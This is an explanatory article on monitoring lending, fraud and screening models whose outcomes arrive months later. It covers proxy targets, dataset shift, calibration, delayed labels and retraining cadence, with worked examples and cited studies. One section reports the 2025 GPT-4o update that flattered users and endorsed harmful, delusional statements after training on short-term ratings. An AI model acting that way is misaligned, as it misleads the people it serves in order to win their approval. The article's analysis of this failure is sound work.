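# Monitoring automated decisions whose outcomes arrive months later

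## Why late outcomes make a decision system hard to check

Lenders, card companies and online sellers use automated systems to decide within seconds whether to grant a loan, let a payment through or ship goods on credit. Most of these systems combine a statistical model, which estimates how likely a case is to go wrong, with a fixed rule that turns the estimate into an action, such as refusing every applicant above a certain risk. To check whether the system does its job, its owner compares the estimates with what happened. This takes a day for a weather forecast but a year or more for a loan. In the meantime the system keeps making decisions, often after its owner has retrained it on newer data, and it can drift far from what the owner wanted before anyone has the figures to notice.

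A hypothetical lender receives 5,000 applications a month and approves 2,000, each for a $10,000 loan repaid in monthly instalments over three years. It therefore lends $20 million a month. Its model predicts that 5% of the approved loans, or 100 of each month's 2,000, will default within a year. The lender retrains the model monthly.

### One loan from application to maturity

An applicant fills in a loan form on 10 January 2026. The model takes her income, debts and repayment history as inputs and returns a score, a 4% probability of default. The lender's rule is to approve applicants who score below a cut-off, and she does, so she gets the money the same day. The lender stores the inputs, model version, score, rule and action in a *decision record*.

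A common definition of default is a payment 90 days overdue within 12 months of the start of the loan. Under this definition, a borrower whose loan starts on 10 January 2026 and whose first instalment is due on 10 February can default on 11 May at the earliest, four months in, even if she never pays anything. If she makes every payment, the lender counts her as a good borrower only when the 12-month window closes on 10 January 2027. For monitoring purposes, the loan reaches *maturity* on that date, although she still owes two years of instalments. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls the time between decision and result the *blind period*.

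Bad news therefore arrives before good news. *Concept Drift Monitoring and Diagnostics of Supervised Learning Models via Score Vectors* (2020) works with credit accounts and a nine-month window, and there each day's fresh results consist of the accounts that defaulted that day plus the accounts that reached nine months without a default. Card fraud follows the same pattern, according to *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024): frauds surface quickly, while most genuine transactions count as genuine only after a set period has run out. If the invented lender looked in June at those January loans whose results were final, it would see nothing but defaults. (The 3,000 applicants it refuses each month never produce a result at all, which is a separate difficulty.)

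A single loan can't show whether a 4% estimate was right, so the lender tracks all the January loans together as a *cohort*, also called a "vintage". When it makes the loans, it sets an *expected curve*, the cumulative default rate it predicts for the cohort at each month. The curve stays at zero for the first few months, because no borrower can be 90 days overdue yet, and reaches 5% at month 12.

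By the time the January cohort matures, the lender has made twelve more cohorts, 24,000 loans worth $240 million, and has retrained the model twelve times. The delay also makes the training data old. Amed, Chan and Banerjee (2025) point out in *PDx* that with a 12-month default target, the data behind a model are already 12 months old on the day it goes live. The newest mature loans available to the January 2026 model date from January 2025, and the outcomes of the loans it approves are not known until January 2027, two years later. Regulated firms lengthen the gap further, as Solozobov notes, because they validate new software manually before releasing it.

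### How long the wait lasts

The 12-month window is a convention, and lenders choose others. *LendNova* (2026), a study of credit scoring with language models, counts a card account as bad if within 18 months it falls 90 days overdue or the lender writes it off. For American mortgages, *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (2026) checks whether each loan becomes 90 days delinquent in the 24 months after its twelfth month, so the result comes three years after the loan. One of the data sets that Amed and colleagues use, from an Indian two-wheeler lender, has a target of 30 days overdue within three months. A short window gives a result sooner, but it shows only whether a borrower fell behind early, and many people who pay a month late go on to repay in full.

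Payment fraud outcomes arrive sooner than credit outcomes. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, puts the delay at 30 to 180 days. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TRIDENT-Seq*, measured it at the payment company Ant International for payments made in April and May 2026. About 66% of the fraud reports had arrived by day 30, 86% by day 60, 94% by day 90 and 99% by day 135. These are shares of the reports that had arrived when the company drew its data, so later reports would lower them slightly. Darmon, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *proxymate*, describe nonpayment at Meta, the owner of Facebook, as an outcome that takes 60 days or more to mature.

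Medicine has similar delays. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which enrolled 106,000 women, radiologists used AI support to read mammograms. The early results were good, with Lund University reporting 29% more detected cancers and 44% less reading work. But a screening system can also miss a cancer, and a miss becomes known only when a doctor later diagnoses the disease. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) counts cancers that appear between two screening rounds or within two years of the last one. The participants did not complete their two-year follow-up until December 2025.

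| Decision | Event that settles it | Typical delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let a card payment through | A fraud report or disputed charge, or none | 1 to 6 months | Solozobov |
| Serve an online customer before payment | The customer pays or does not | 60 days or more | Darmon and colleagues |
| Grant an instalment loan | The borrower repays or defaults | 12 to 36 months | Solozobov |
| Clear a mammogram with AI support | A cancer appears later, or none | Up to 2 years | Gommers and colleagues |

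Solozobov's range for how long loan outcomes take to arrive extends to the end of the contract. The invented lender's 12-month window is at the bottom of that range because it ends while the borrower is still repaying the loan.

### Intended result, target and outcome

The lender wants borrowers who can afford the debt and who repay it with interest over the whole life of the loan. This is the *intended result*. Three years is a long time to wait for training data, so the lender trains its model on a quantity it can measure sooner, default within 12 months. This is the *optimised target*. The *outcome* is what the borrower actually did.

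A system can go wrong in two different ways. The first is that the model predicts its target badly. Suppose the model predicted 100 defaults in the January cohort, and by the time the cohort matures there have been 160. Although the lender has to wait for the outcomes, comparing them with the prediction exposes the error.

Now suppose instead that exactly 100 borrowers default in the first year, but another 250 stop paying in the second and third years, when the lender had expected 120. The model predicted first-year defaults correctly, as the lender trained it to do, so every 12-month comparison shows no problem even though the loans are bad. More 12-month data will not help, nor will a model that predicts first-year defaults more accurately. The lender has to track the loans for longer than 12 months or find another measure of what it wanted.

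Details in the definition of an outcome can create the same gap. The mortgage study counts a borrower who pays the whole loan off early as a non-default. That rule is sensible for measuring credit risk, but a lender that earns its money from interest may well prefer a borrower who keeps the loan. Darmon and colleagues make the general statistical point that a valid inference about a stand-in measure does not guarantee a valid inference about the outcome it stands for. Twelve-month default is such a stand-in, even when it is used as the training label.

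### Three kinds of shift

Even with the right target, a model that was accurate last year can become inaccurate because the world has changed. Here, X stands for the inputs and Y for the outcome, with Y = 1 for a default. The mix of borrowers, P(X), can change, and so can the default risk of a borrower with given inputs, P(Y|X), and the overall default rate, P(Y), also called the base rate.

*Covariate shift* is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. For example, the lender starts to advertise on a student website, and more people with short credit histories apply, but they are as risky as such applicants always were. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives rising wages as an example, but if prices rise too, the same income buys less and the risk attached to it changes, so P(Y|X) changes as well.

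*Concept drift* is a change in P(Y|X), so that the same applicant now carries a different risk. For example, a rival app might begin lending to people with short credit histories, who then take on a second debt that the first lender cannot see. Qian and colleagues mention sudden changes in the economy as another cause. They also note that when a lender changes its interest rate, the same borrower's risk may change.

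A *change in the base rate*, also called prior probability shift, is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays the same. In a mild recession, for example, more people default, but defaulters as a group look the same as before, and so do repayers.

Some arithmetic separates the three. Let a quarter of the 2,000 approved borrowers have short histories and an 8% default rate, and let the rest default at 4%. That gives the 5% overall. Each kind of shift can push the overall rate to 6%, or 120 defaults:

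| | Share with short histories | Their default rate | Default rate of the rest | Overall rate | Rate the old model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 25% | 8% | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| Covariate shift | 50% | 8% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Concept drift | 25% | 12% | 4% | 6% | 5% |
| Base-rate change | 25.2% | 9.5% | 4.8% | 6% | 5% |

Under covariate shift, the lender sees the change in the applications immediately, and the model's forecast changes with it. This is harmless only if the model was right about both groups. *Shift Happens* (2021) warns that covariate shift can hurt any classifier that is not the best possible one. If the model learned the 8% from a handful of borrowers and got it wrong, the error now affects twice as many loans.

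Under concept drift, the applications look the same and the forecast stays at 5%, so checks that need no outcomes cannot detect this change during the blind period, although they can catch many others. Solozobov lists covariate shift as observable without outcomes, concept drift as not observable, and a base-rate change as partly observable. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) treats a base-rate change as also changing P(X). Here, a base-rate change is hard to detect because it moves P(X) by only three borrowers in 2,000, while chance alone moves that count by about 19 from one month to the next.

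The third row of changes also overlaps with the second more than the names suggest, because everyone's risk has risen and so P(Y|X) has changed too. The base-rate case differs in that the odds of default go up by the same factor, about 1.2, for every borrower. Qian and colleagues restrict the pure form to problems in which the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms, and they take the causes to run the other way in lending. For a lender, then, a moving base rate is best treated as a sign of another change that still has to be identified.

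### Ranking and calibration

A model can rank borrowers correctly and still get the level of risk wrong. For example, if a recession doubles every borrower's risk, three borrowers with predicted risks of 2%, 4% and 8% now have risks of 4%, 8% and 16%. The ranking is still correct, but across the cohort 200 loans default instead of the predicted 100. The model has lost its *calibration*, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Conversely, if 5% of a cohort defaults, a model that predicts 5% for every borrower is perfectly calibrated for the cohort as a whole but doesn't distinguish riskier borrowers from safer ones.

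The usual measure of ranking is the AUC, the area under a curve that plots the share of defaulters a model catches against the share of good borrowers it wrongly flags. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen good borrower, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, doubling every predicted risk doesn't change it.

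Whether ranking or calibration matters depends on how the scores are used. A lender that accepts the 2,000 safest of 5,000 applicants needs only the ranking. It needs calibration if it sets interest rates by risk, puts money aside for losses or refuses everyone above a stated probability of default. Darmon and colleagues treat the two properties as independent. They correct poor calibration by refitting the scores to observed outcomes with a simple curve. They know of no such correction for poor ranking, so the owner has to retrain or replace the model.

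Amed and colleagues simulated deployment on three data sets of real loans, left the models unchanged, and found that the AUC fell by 4%, 7% and 16%. The smallest fall was in personal loans from Lending Club, an American peer-to-peer lender, although the share of bad loans there had dropped from 18.6% in the training data to 11.8% in production. The largest was in Indian two-wheeler loans, where the share of bad loans had barely changed, from 17.7% to 17.1%, so a lender that tracked only its overall default rate would have missed the problem.

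## When a short-term target departs from the long-term result

The hypothetical lender trains its model on 12-month default because full repayment takes three years to observe. Managers face the same problem with employees. A lender can hardly pay a bonus in 2029 to an employee who approved a loan in 2026 and left in 2027, so it rewards something it can measure within months.

A short-term target does little harm if it ranks loan applicants in roughly the same order as the long-term result. Where the rankings differ, a model trained to predict early default rejects people who would have missed early payments but later repaid everything, and it approves people who pay on time for a year and then stop. Predicting early default more accurately can make both mistakes more frequent.

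### A lender that rewarded early repayment

The most detailed evidence comes from a British lender where people, not software, made the decisions. *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, 2021) covers 45,507 first-time applications that 254 loan examiners handled in the lender's branches between May 2012 and December 2014. A typical first loan was just under £300 for five or six months, at interest rates averaging about 600%. A borrower in good standing after one month could top the loan back up to its original amount, and the lender's profit came largely from these top-ups over the next one to two years. Repayment of the original loan accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in long-run profit. Although 35% of first loans ended in default, the average borrower paid the lender £267 more than they received from it.

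Examiners could only approve or reject loans, while the lender set the amount, interest rate and instalments. It paid examiners a fixed salary plus a bonus that rose with the number of loans they issued and fell with the number that went into default "within the first few months". The exact terms are confidential, and the lender changed the length of this default period several times. A longer-term bonus would have been hard to run because examiners had a six-month turnover rate of 62%.

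The study therefore used its own definitions. *Short-run default* means that the applicant defaulted on their first loan with the lender; applicants who took no loan count as zero. The researchers also tried measuring default within the first month and again found no evidence of bias against immigrant or older applicants. *Long-run profit* is everything the applicant paid on the first loan and all later ones, minus everything the lender paid out to that applicant. It leaves out the cost of making and servicing the loans. The payment data end in February 2015, so for applicants from late 2014, long-run profit covers only a few months.

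The researchers could compare examiners fairly because of how the lender assigned applicants. A receptionist took each applicant's details, and a blind rotation then assigned native-born applicants to any examiner working that day. The same rotation assigned foreign-born applicants who did not speak English to examiners of their own background. Strict and lenient examiners therefore saw similar applicants within the same branch, month and nationality.

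Suppose two examiners each see 100 such applicants, and the lenient one lends to 70 and the strict one to 60. If the lenient examiner's applicants bring in £3,000 more profit in total, the ten extra borrowers bring in £300 each on average. These ten are the *marginal* applicants, whose loans depended on which examiner they saw. An examiner who pursued long-run profit would stop lending at the same expected profit in every group. If marginal immigrants are more profitable than marginal native-born applicants, examiners must have held immigrants to a higher standard.

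They did turn out more profitable, by £570 on average. Marginal native-born applicants brought in £197, so the immigrants brought in almost four times as much. Older applicants, meaning those aged 32 or over, brought in £347 more than younger ones. On the measure behind the bonus, the gaps were not statistically significant:

| Marginal applicants compared | Difference in long-run profit (standard error) | Difference in first-loan default (standard error) |
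|---|---|---|
| Immigrant with native-born | £570 more (£173) | 2.5 points lower (11.4) |
| Older with younger | £347 more (£163) | 14.4 points lower (10.4) |
| Female with male | £10 less (£128) | 8.3 points lower (11.9) |

The lack of a significant gap in the last column does not show that there is no gap. The standard errors are large enough that the study could have missed a sizeable difference in default, and the estimate for older applicants is not close to zero.

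### Why a neutral bonus produced unequal lending

Dobbie and colleagues explain the pattern with a short model. Let L be an applicant's long-run profit and S the short-run outcome that the bonus rewards. For group g, S = β<sub>g</sub>L plus noise, where β<sub>g</sub> expresses how strongly long-run profit shows up in the short-run measure. The examiner receives b for each unit of S and sees a cost t in making the loan. She approves when b × β<sub>g</sub> × E[L] is at least t, where E[L] is the profit she expects. Rearranged, the condition is:

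E[L] ≥ t / (b × β<sub>g</sub>)

If t/b is £100, a group with β = 0.5 needs an expected long-run profit of £200 to get a loan, while a group with β = 0.25 needs £400. This gap arises because the examiner's bonus rewards her less for each pound of the second group's profit, even if she has no prejudice and judges everyone's prospects correctly. One likely reason for a low β is a lack of savings, since a borrower with little cash may miss payments after a bad month and still be a profitable customer over two years. The researchers found signs of this in credit scores but lacked the income and spending records to test it.

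The study divided examiners into five groups by leniency. The second most lenient group refused 8.5 percentage points more applicants than the most lenient group. Its default rate, the short-term target that the bonus rewarded examiners for reducing, was 2.3 points lower, but its profit, the long-term result, was £29 lower per applicant. On profit, the examiners did worse than a rule that refused people at random. A machine-learning model that refused the same number could have cut default by 4.8 points or, if it ranked people by long-run profit instead, raised profit by £38 per applicant. The researchers call the examiners nearly as effective as the model at reducing default, but the examiners achieved less than half the model's reduction. More experienced examiners were slightly better than newer colleagues at avoiding default and relatively worse at finding profit.

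Prejudice, the obvious alternative explanation, fits the evidence poorly. The assignment rule typically gave immigrants an examiner of the same background, and there was no clear gap in short-run default. However, the default estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate amount of prejudice.

According to the study, a rule based on predicted long-run profit would have earned the lender £55 more per applicant, or 21%. Among marginal applicants, the gain would have been £163, or 61%. Both figures rest on the strong assumptions that the model's predictions are exactly right for people who never had a loan and that examiners used no relevant information missing from the data. The lender also could not lawfully have used every input, but dropping nationality, age and gender reduced the £38 gain above by only £5, to £33.

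These findings come from one lender with an unusual product, and the gap may be much smaller for other loans. A three-year instalment loan without top-ups, for example, leaves less room for the first months to mislead. Human examiners made the lending decisions, and the researchers tested their algorithm only on past applications. Bonuses don't influence an algorithm, but one trained on first-loan default has the same short-term target and will apply it to every applicant, while an examiner sometimes departs from it by mistake or on reflection. Long-run profit is also the intended result only for the lender. For a regulator who wants debt to be affordable, profit on a 600% loan would be another proxy. The study could not estimate whether the extra loans would have left borrowers better off.

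### Zillow and the difference between a bad forecast and a wrong target

A costly surprise can come after a long delay even when the target is right. Zillow Offers, which the American property company Zillow began in 2018, bought houses to resell, so its purchase prices depended on what it expected each house to sell for months later. In November 2021 Zillow announced that it would close the business. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* reports that Zillow did so because it had found prices more than about six months ahead too hard to forecast and because the business would have needed too much capital.

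Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032 in the third quarter of 2021, according to Michigan Public (2021). Zillow Group (2021) reported a write-down of about $304 million for that quarter because it had paid more for homes than it now expected to sell them for. The write-down equals about $31,000 for each home bought that quarter.

The resale price was close to what Zillow wanted to know, but its forecasts of that price were wrong. Comparing forecasts with completed sales reveals such errors, but only after the homes sell. Zillow wrote down its unsold homes earlier, as soon as its estimates of future prices fell. Even so, it expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on homes it had yet to buy. At the British lender, comparing predicted with actual first-loan defaults would not have revealed a problem with the target, however long the lender waited.

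### Ratings given before the consequences

Companies that train language models face the same choice of target. They want answers that serve people well, but the feedback they can collect immediately is whether a user liked an answer. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* records that the new version endorsed harmful and delusional statements and that OpenAI withdrew it four days later. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback and not accounting for how people's use of the chatbot changes over time. The company promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

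In a longer follow-up, OpenAI explained that its changes had weakened the main reward signal, the score that training tries to raise, which had held flattery in check. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI says that one of these changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It adds that several changes had each looked beneficial alone and may have increased flattery only in combination. This is a company's early, tentative diagnosis of its own failure, and it does not isolate how much harm the ratings did.

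Before release, offline evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. According to an analysis in the newsletter Interconnects, these tests measured engagement time and thumbs-up ratings. User approval was therefore part of both the model's training and its evaluation, so a model that had learned to please people was bound to do well. OpenAI's expert testers, who talked to the model, did sense that something was off. They could because flattery is visible in the answer itself, whereas a loan approval doesn't show that the borrower will stop paying in the second year.

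The usual method of training a model on human ratings, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), steers it towards answers that evaluators prefer when they read them. A borrower might ask an assistant whether she can repay a loan early without a fee. A confident but wrong yes earns a high rating, because she learns about the fee only when she tries to repay. *RLHS* (2025) proposes "hindsight simulation", in which the evaluator rates the advice after seeing a simulated account of what would follow from it.

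*RLHS* compares the two procedures in simulations of three tasks in which a model acts as a consultant, and also reports experiments with people. Compared with training on immediate ratings, training on hindsight ratings significantly improved utility (how well users fared), while satisfaction stayed high. There was also some evidence that the benefit carried over from one task to another. The results support the view that the timing of feedback matters, since the method keeps human ratings but changes what evaluators know when they give them. However, simulated consequences are still forecasts, and *RLHS* warns that a simple simulated query may miss cause and effect in long, multistage processes, which include a three-year loan.

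### What an overseer has to measure

The invented lender can make the British lender's mistake even if all its model's predictions are correct. Suppose half of its 2,000 January borrowers have steady salaries and half have irregular incomes. Of the salaried borrowers, 3% default in the first year and another 11% in the second and third years, perhaps because they take on more debt once their record looks good. Of those with irregular incomes, 7% default in the first year and another 1% in the next two. A first-year default costs the lender $8,500, while a later one costs $4,500 because the borrower has repaid more by then.

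The model predicts 3% and 7%, and both figures are correct. The lender sees that salaried applicants default less, lowers its cut-off, and fills all 2,000 places with them:

| | Half salaried, half irregular | All salaried |
|---|---|---|
| First-year defaults, predicted | 100 | 60 |
| First-year defaults, actual | 100 | 60 |
| Defaults in years two and three | 120 | 220 |
| Total loss | $1.39 million | $1.50 million |

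Under the new policy, first-year defaults fall by 40% and the model remains perfectly calibrated, but each monthly cohort loses $110,000 more. Retraining the model every month would only lead to the same policy.

The overseer has to measure the long-run result. This lender would follow every cohort past month 12 to the end of the contract and record all the money it received, including interest and anything recovered after a default. Loans from January 2023 reached the end of their three years in January 2026, so the lender can now use them to test its target. It sorts them into bands by predicted 12-month default and checks whether the safer bands also lost less over three years. It repeats this within groups such as salaried and irregular earners, since the target may track the result well in one group and badly in another. If the bands rank differently by three-year loss, the target is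 at fault, however accurate the predictions of 12-month default were. Loans this old can't show whether the target and the final result diverged last year, so lenders also try to predict the final result from several early signs.

Comparing group averages can also understate the problem. At the British lender, the average immigrant borrower brought in only £102 more than the average native-born borrower, but the gap was £570 among borrowers who were only just approved. Dobbie and colleagues could measure this second gap because the lender's 254 examiners disagreed about whom to accept. An automated system applies one cut-off to everybody, so identical applicants get the same answer. To recreate the comparison, the lender would have to vary the cut-off at random for a small share of applicants and follow those loans to the end.

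## Retraining faster than outcomes arrive

The hypothetical lender retrains its model every month but needs a year to find out how a month's loans turned out. If outcomes take D months to mature and a new version goes live every R months, about D/R newer versions go live before the lender can judge the first one. For this lender, D/R is 12. The outcomes of the January 2026 loans are complete in January 2027, nearly a year after the version that approved them left service, and by then the thirteenth version is making the decisions. A payment company that retrains weekly and waits 90 days for fraud reports releases about 13 newer versions before it can judge the first one.

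The first version's results are more useful for judging the thirteenth when the two have more in common. If each version is trained on the latest 36 mature cohorts, each retraining replaces one cohort, so twelve retrainings replace a third of the data. The two models will usually be similar unless the lender has also added inputs or rewritten code.

Frequent releases also leave little evidence about each version. A version used for one month approves 2,000 loans, of which about 100 default, and that number typically varies by about 10 by chance. If a fault raised it to 115, the lender could easily attribute the increase to chance. A version used for a year would have 1,200 expected defaults, with a chance variation of about 34. The same fault would add 180 defaults, which would be hard to mistake for chance.

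The lender could try to judge a version sooner by filling in the missing outcomes. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, count each pending case according to the model's own predicted probability and correct the count when the real outcome arrives. The early estimate is only as good as the model's calibration. If the model predicts 5% for a cohort whose actual rate turns out to be 8%, the estimate starts at 5%. On real data, the method recovered recall (the share of actual positives, such as real frauds, that a model catches) in some settings but only partly corrected other measures.

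### What a new version can learn from

At the end of January 2027, the lender has 24,000 loans from 2026 on which to train its next version. Only the 2,000 from January have complete outcomes. Suppose the 100 defaults in each cohort become visible on this timetable:

| Months since the loan | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defaults visible so far | 0 | 5 | 15 | 28 | 41 | 54 | 67 | 80 | 90 | 100 |

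The twelve cohorts are between one and twelve months old. They will produce 1,200 defaults in all, but only 480 are visible so far. The default rate in the training data therefore depends on which loans the lender includes:

| Training data | Defaults | Loans | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2026 loans, counting "no default yet" as good | 480 | 24,000 | 2% |
| All 2026 loans whose outcome is final | 480 | 2,380 | 20% |
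| January 2026 loans only | 100 | 2,000 | 5% |

The 2% rate is too low because 720 future defaulters are recorded as good borrowers. The 20% rate is too high because it includes the early defaults from the February to December cohorts but leaves out everyone in those cohorts who is still paying. Only the January loans give the right rate.

A lender that knew its data showed a default rate of 2% instead of 5% could correct its predictions by multiplying them all by 2.5 if the missing defaults were spread evenly across all kinds of borrowers, but they often aren't. Suppose the lender began advertising on a student website in July 2026, and half of its borrowers since then have been students. Of the students, 10% default within a year, against 5% of everyone else. By the end of January, the 6,000 student loans show 48 defaults, a rate of 0.8%. The other 18,000 loans show 456, or 2.5%, because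 two-thirds of them date from the first half of the year and have had more time to default. A model trained on these data would rank the students as the safer group, although their risk is twice as high, and multiplying its predictions by 2.5 wouldn't change the ranking.

Training only on complete outcomes avoids this error. But the first student loans don't mature until July 2027, so until then the model has no students in its training data and has to score them by their resemblance to earlier borrowers.

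### Modelling whether and when

Online advertisers had the same problem earlier, because a customer may buy something days or weeks after clicking on an advertisement. In 2014, Olivier Chapelle, then at the advertising company Criteo, published a model that treats a missing purchase as an unfinished observation. It estimates together whether the customer will ever buy and, if so, how long the purchase will take.

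In lending terms, let p(x) be the probability that a borrower with inputs x eventually defaults, and let λ(x) be the speed at which defaults of that kind appear. Chapelle assumed that the delay follows an exponential distribution. Each loan then contributes one of two terms to the likelihood, the quantity that training maximises:

- Default seen at age d: p(x) × λ(x) × e<sup>−λ(x)d</sup>
- No default seen by age a: 1 − p(x) + p(x) × e<sup>−λ(x)a</sup>

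The second term is the probability of a clean record, either because the borrower will never default, which has probability 1 − p(x), or because she will default but hasn't yet. For a loan made yesterday, a is close to zero and the term is close to 1 whatever p(x) is, so the loan has almost no influence on the model. As the loan ages without a default, it counts more and more as evidence that the borrower will never default.

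The exponential distribution suits clicks better than loans, because it makes default most likely in the first days, when no borrower can be 90 days overdue. The lender can replace it with its own timetable. If F(a) is the share of eventual defaults visible at age a, the second term becomes 1 − p(x)F(a). At the end of January, the 1,000 student loans from July are six months old and F is 28%, so they provide as much information about the default rate as roughly 280 complete loans. August's loans count as 150, September's as 50 and later months' loans as zero. Dividing the 48 student defaults by 480 instead of 6,000 gives 10%, the correct rate. The estimate is rough, with a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, compared with 0.4 once all 6,000 loans have matured.

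The estimated default rate also depends on the timetable, which the lender learned from borrowers who were not students. If students who default do so sooner, so that twice the usual share of their defaults is visible at each loan age up to six months, the same 48 defaults imply a rate of 5%. Early data alone can't distinguish a group with a high default rate and normal timing from a group with an ordinary default rate whose defaults come early.

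### Provisional labels at Meta

Borrowers show signs of trouble before they default, and a lender can use those signs to label recent loans provisionally. *Mind the Gap* (Sarig, Guy and colleagues, 2025) describes this approach for models at Meta that predict whether a user will fail to pay for a service or whether a transaction will be reversed. The true labels arrive weeks or months later, and the behaviour that precedes nonpayment changes quickly in the meantime. The researchers therefore trained the models on "pseudo-labels", short-term stand-ins for the final result that they built from signals appearing after the transaction.

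Using pseudo-labels instead of old, complete labels replaces bias with variance. The old labels are accurate for the time they cover, but conditions may have changed since then, and this drift causes *bias*. Pseudo-labels describe current conditions but are wrong for many individual cases, which adds *variance*. The two combine as total error² = bias² + variance.

For the hypothetical lender, a default rate estimated from 24,000 mature loans has a chance error of only 0.14 percentage points, but it misses any change since those loans were made. Suppose pseudo-labels on recent loans capture the change with a chance error of 0.6 points. The pseudo-labels are far better if the true rate has risen by 2 points, but the old loans are better if it has risen by 0.3 points, because their total error is then about 0.33 points. The two errors are equal when the rise is just under 0.6 points.

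Sarig and colleagues report a favourable trade-off between the two errors in offline and online experiments on several of Meta's nonpayment systems. When they deployed the method on live traffic, revenue net of unpaid bills and reversed transactions rose by a statistically significant amount. The live result is the stronger evidence because it measures money instead of agreement with a provisional label. However, bills in Meta's business settle within months, and a lender running the same trial would wait at least a year for its result.

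The arithmetic above also holds only if the mistakes in the pseudo-labels are random. If a fault in a banking app makes thousands of reliable borrowers miss their first payment, their pseudo-labels are all wrong in the same direction, and collecting more labels doesn't help. Using pseudo-labels to evaluate a system, rather than to train it, has further problems.

### How each version shapes the next one's data

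A model that approves loans also determines which loans its successors learn from. If the lender trains only on complete outcomes, the fourteenth version is the first to learn from loans that the first version approved. Training on recent loans whose outcomes are still incomplete shortens this feedback loop to a few months.

Suppose the lender goes ahead and trains on all its 2026 loans, counting "no default yet" as good. The new version considers students safe, and from February 2027 they receive 1,600 of the 2,000 monthly loans instead of 1,000. The lender keeps retraining every month on its latest twelve cohorts:

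| Trained at the end of | Student default rate in the data | Rate for other borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| March 2027 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| May 2027 | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| June 2027 | 2.9% | 2.7% |
| *True 12-month rate* | *10%* | *5%* |

Five versions in a row favour the riskier group. They lead to 3,000 more student loans than before and 150 extra defaults, which cost about $1.3 million at $8,500 each. The mistake also prolongs itself, because each month's new student loans have no defaults yet and so lower the observed default rate for students. If students had stayed at half of the borrowers, the ranking would have corrected itself a month earlier, at the end of May.

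Wrongful refusals can last much longer. If one version of a model wrongly refuses freelancers, there are no loan outcomes to reveal the mistake. Later versions can learn about freelancers only from old loans, and once those drop out of the training window, the data contains no freelancers at all. Prati and de Faria describe such a model as censoring the outcomes of the people it turns away. Retraining more often only repeats the refusals, so correcting for refused applicants requires separate methods.

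### What delay and age cost

Delay alone doesn't necessarily make a model worse. If borrowers in 2027 behave like borrowers in 2025, a model trained on the 2025 loans will do well. Awad and Sengar (2026), in *When Does Oversampling Help?*, tested 15 continuously learning classifiers on six synthetic and six real data streams, with artificial delays before the labels arrived. They compared each model's first prediction for a case with a later one, made after the model had learned from newly arrived labels. The later predictions recovered the accuracy lost to delay on streams that drifted but made almost no difference on the others. *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021) describes the same pattern in earlier work and warns that ignoring the delay in tests can make a method look unrealistically good. A revised prediction is of limited use to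 a lender, which can set aside more money for a loan it now thinks is risky but can't take the loan back.

Awad and Sengar also examined oversampling, a common remedy when one outcome is rare. It adds synthetic cases of that outcome, here defaulters, to the training data. When labels are delayed, the synthetic defaulters resemble those from before the drift and can reinforce an outdated pattern. Oversampling detectably improved on the revised predictions in only one real-data configuration.

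Parreira and Prati (2026) tested eleven datasets at seven levels of delay. According to Prati and de Faria's summary, measured performance fell as the delay grew. Amed and colleagues give the most direct answer to a separate question, which is how fast a loan model gets worse. They left some models unchanged and also ran a twelve-period contest for each of their three sets of loans. Before each period, they trained new models on the latest data and used whichever did best on a recent test set.

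| Loans | Length of test | AUC of unchanged model, first period | Same model, twelfth period | AUC with retraining, twelfth period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club personal loans | 12 months | 0.697 | 0.679 | 0.701 |
| American small-business loans | 12 quarters | 0.938 | 0.889 | 0.948 |
| Indian two-wheeler loans | 12 months | 0.657 | 0.599 | 0.628 |

The unchanged models lost 2.6%, 5.2% and 8.8% of their AUC from the first period to the twelfth, less than the 4%, 7% and 16% that Amed and colleagues state. The 16% matches the fall from the best month to the worst for the two-wheeler loans, so part of it may be ordinary monthly variation.

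Retraining recovered the whole loss for the personal and small-business loans. It recovered only half for the two-wheeler loans, even though their outcomes arrived after three months and the model was retrained monthly. The speed of decay therefore varies a great deal between products, and a lender has to measure it for its own.

The study's data contain only loans that the real lenders had approved, and the new models scored those loans without affecting which ones were approved. In use, each new model would have changed the next one's training data, and the study can't show the effect of that feedback loop.

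### How often to retrain

Retraining more often makes the training data fresher, but only up to a point. With a 12-month outcome window, the newest complete loans are a year old on the day a version goes live, and they get older while it stays in use:

| Time between releases | Newer versions before the first can be judged | Average age of the newest complete loans during use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 18 months |
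| 3 months | 4 | 13.5 months |
| 1 month | 12 | 12.5 months |
| 1 day | 365 | 12 months |

Moving from yearly to quarterly releases makes the data four and a half months fresher and adds three unjudged versions. Moving from quarterly to monthly releases makes it only one month fresher and adds eight more. For the two-wheeler lender, which has a three-month window, moving from quarterly to monthly releases lowers the average age of the data from 4.5 to 3.5 months, a larger proportional reduction, and raises the number of unjudged versions only from one to three. Since its model also decays fastest, it has good reason to retrain monthly.

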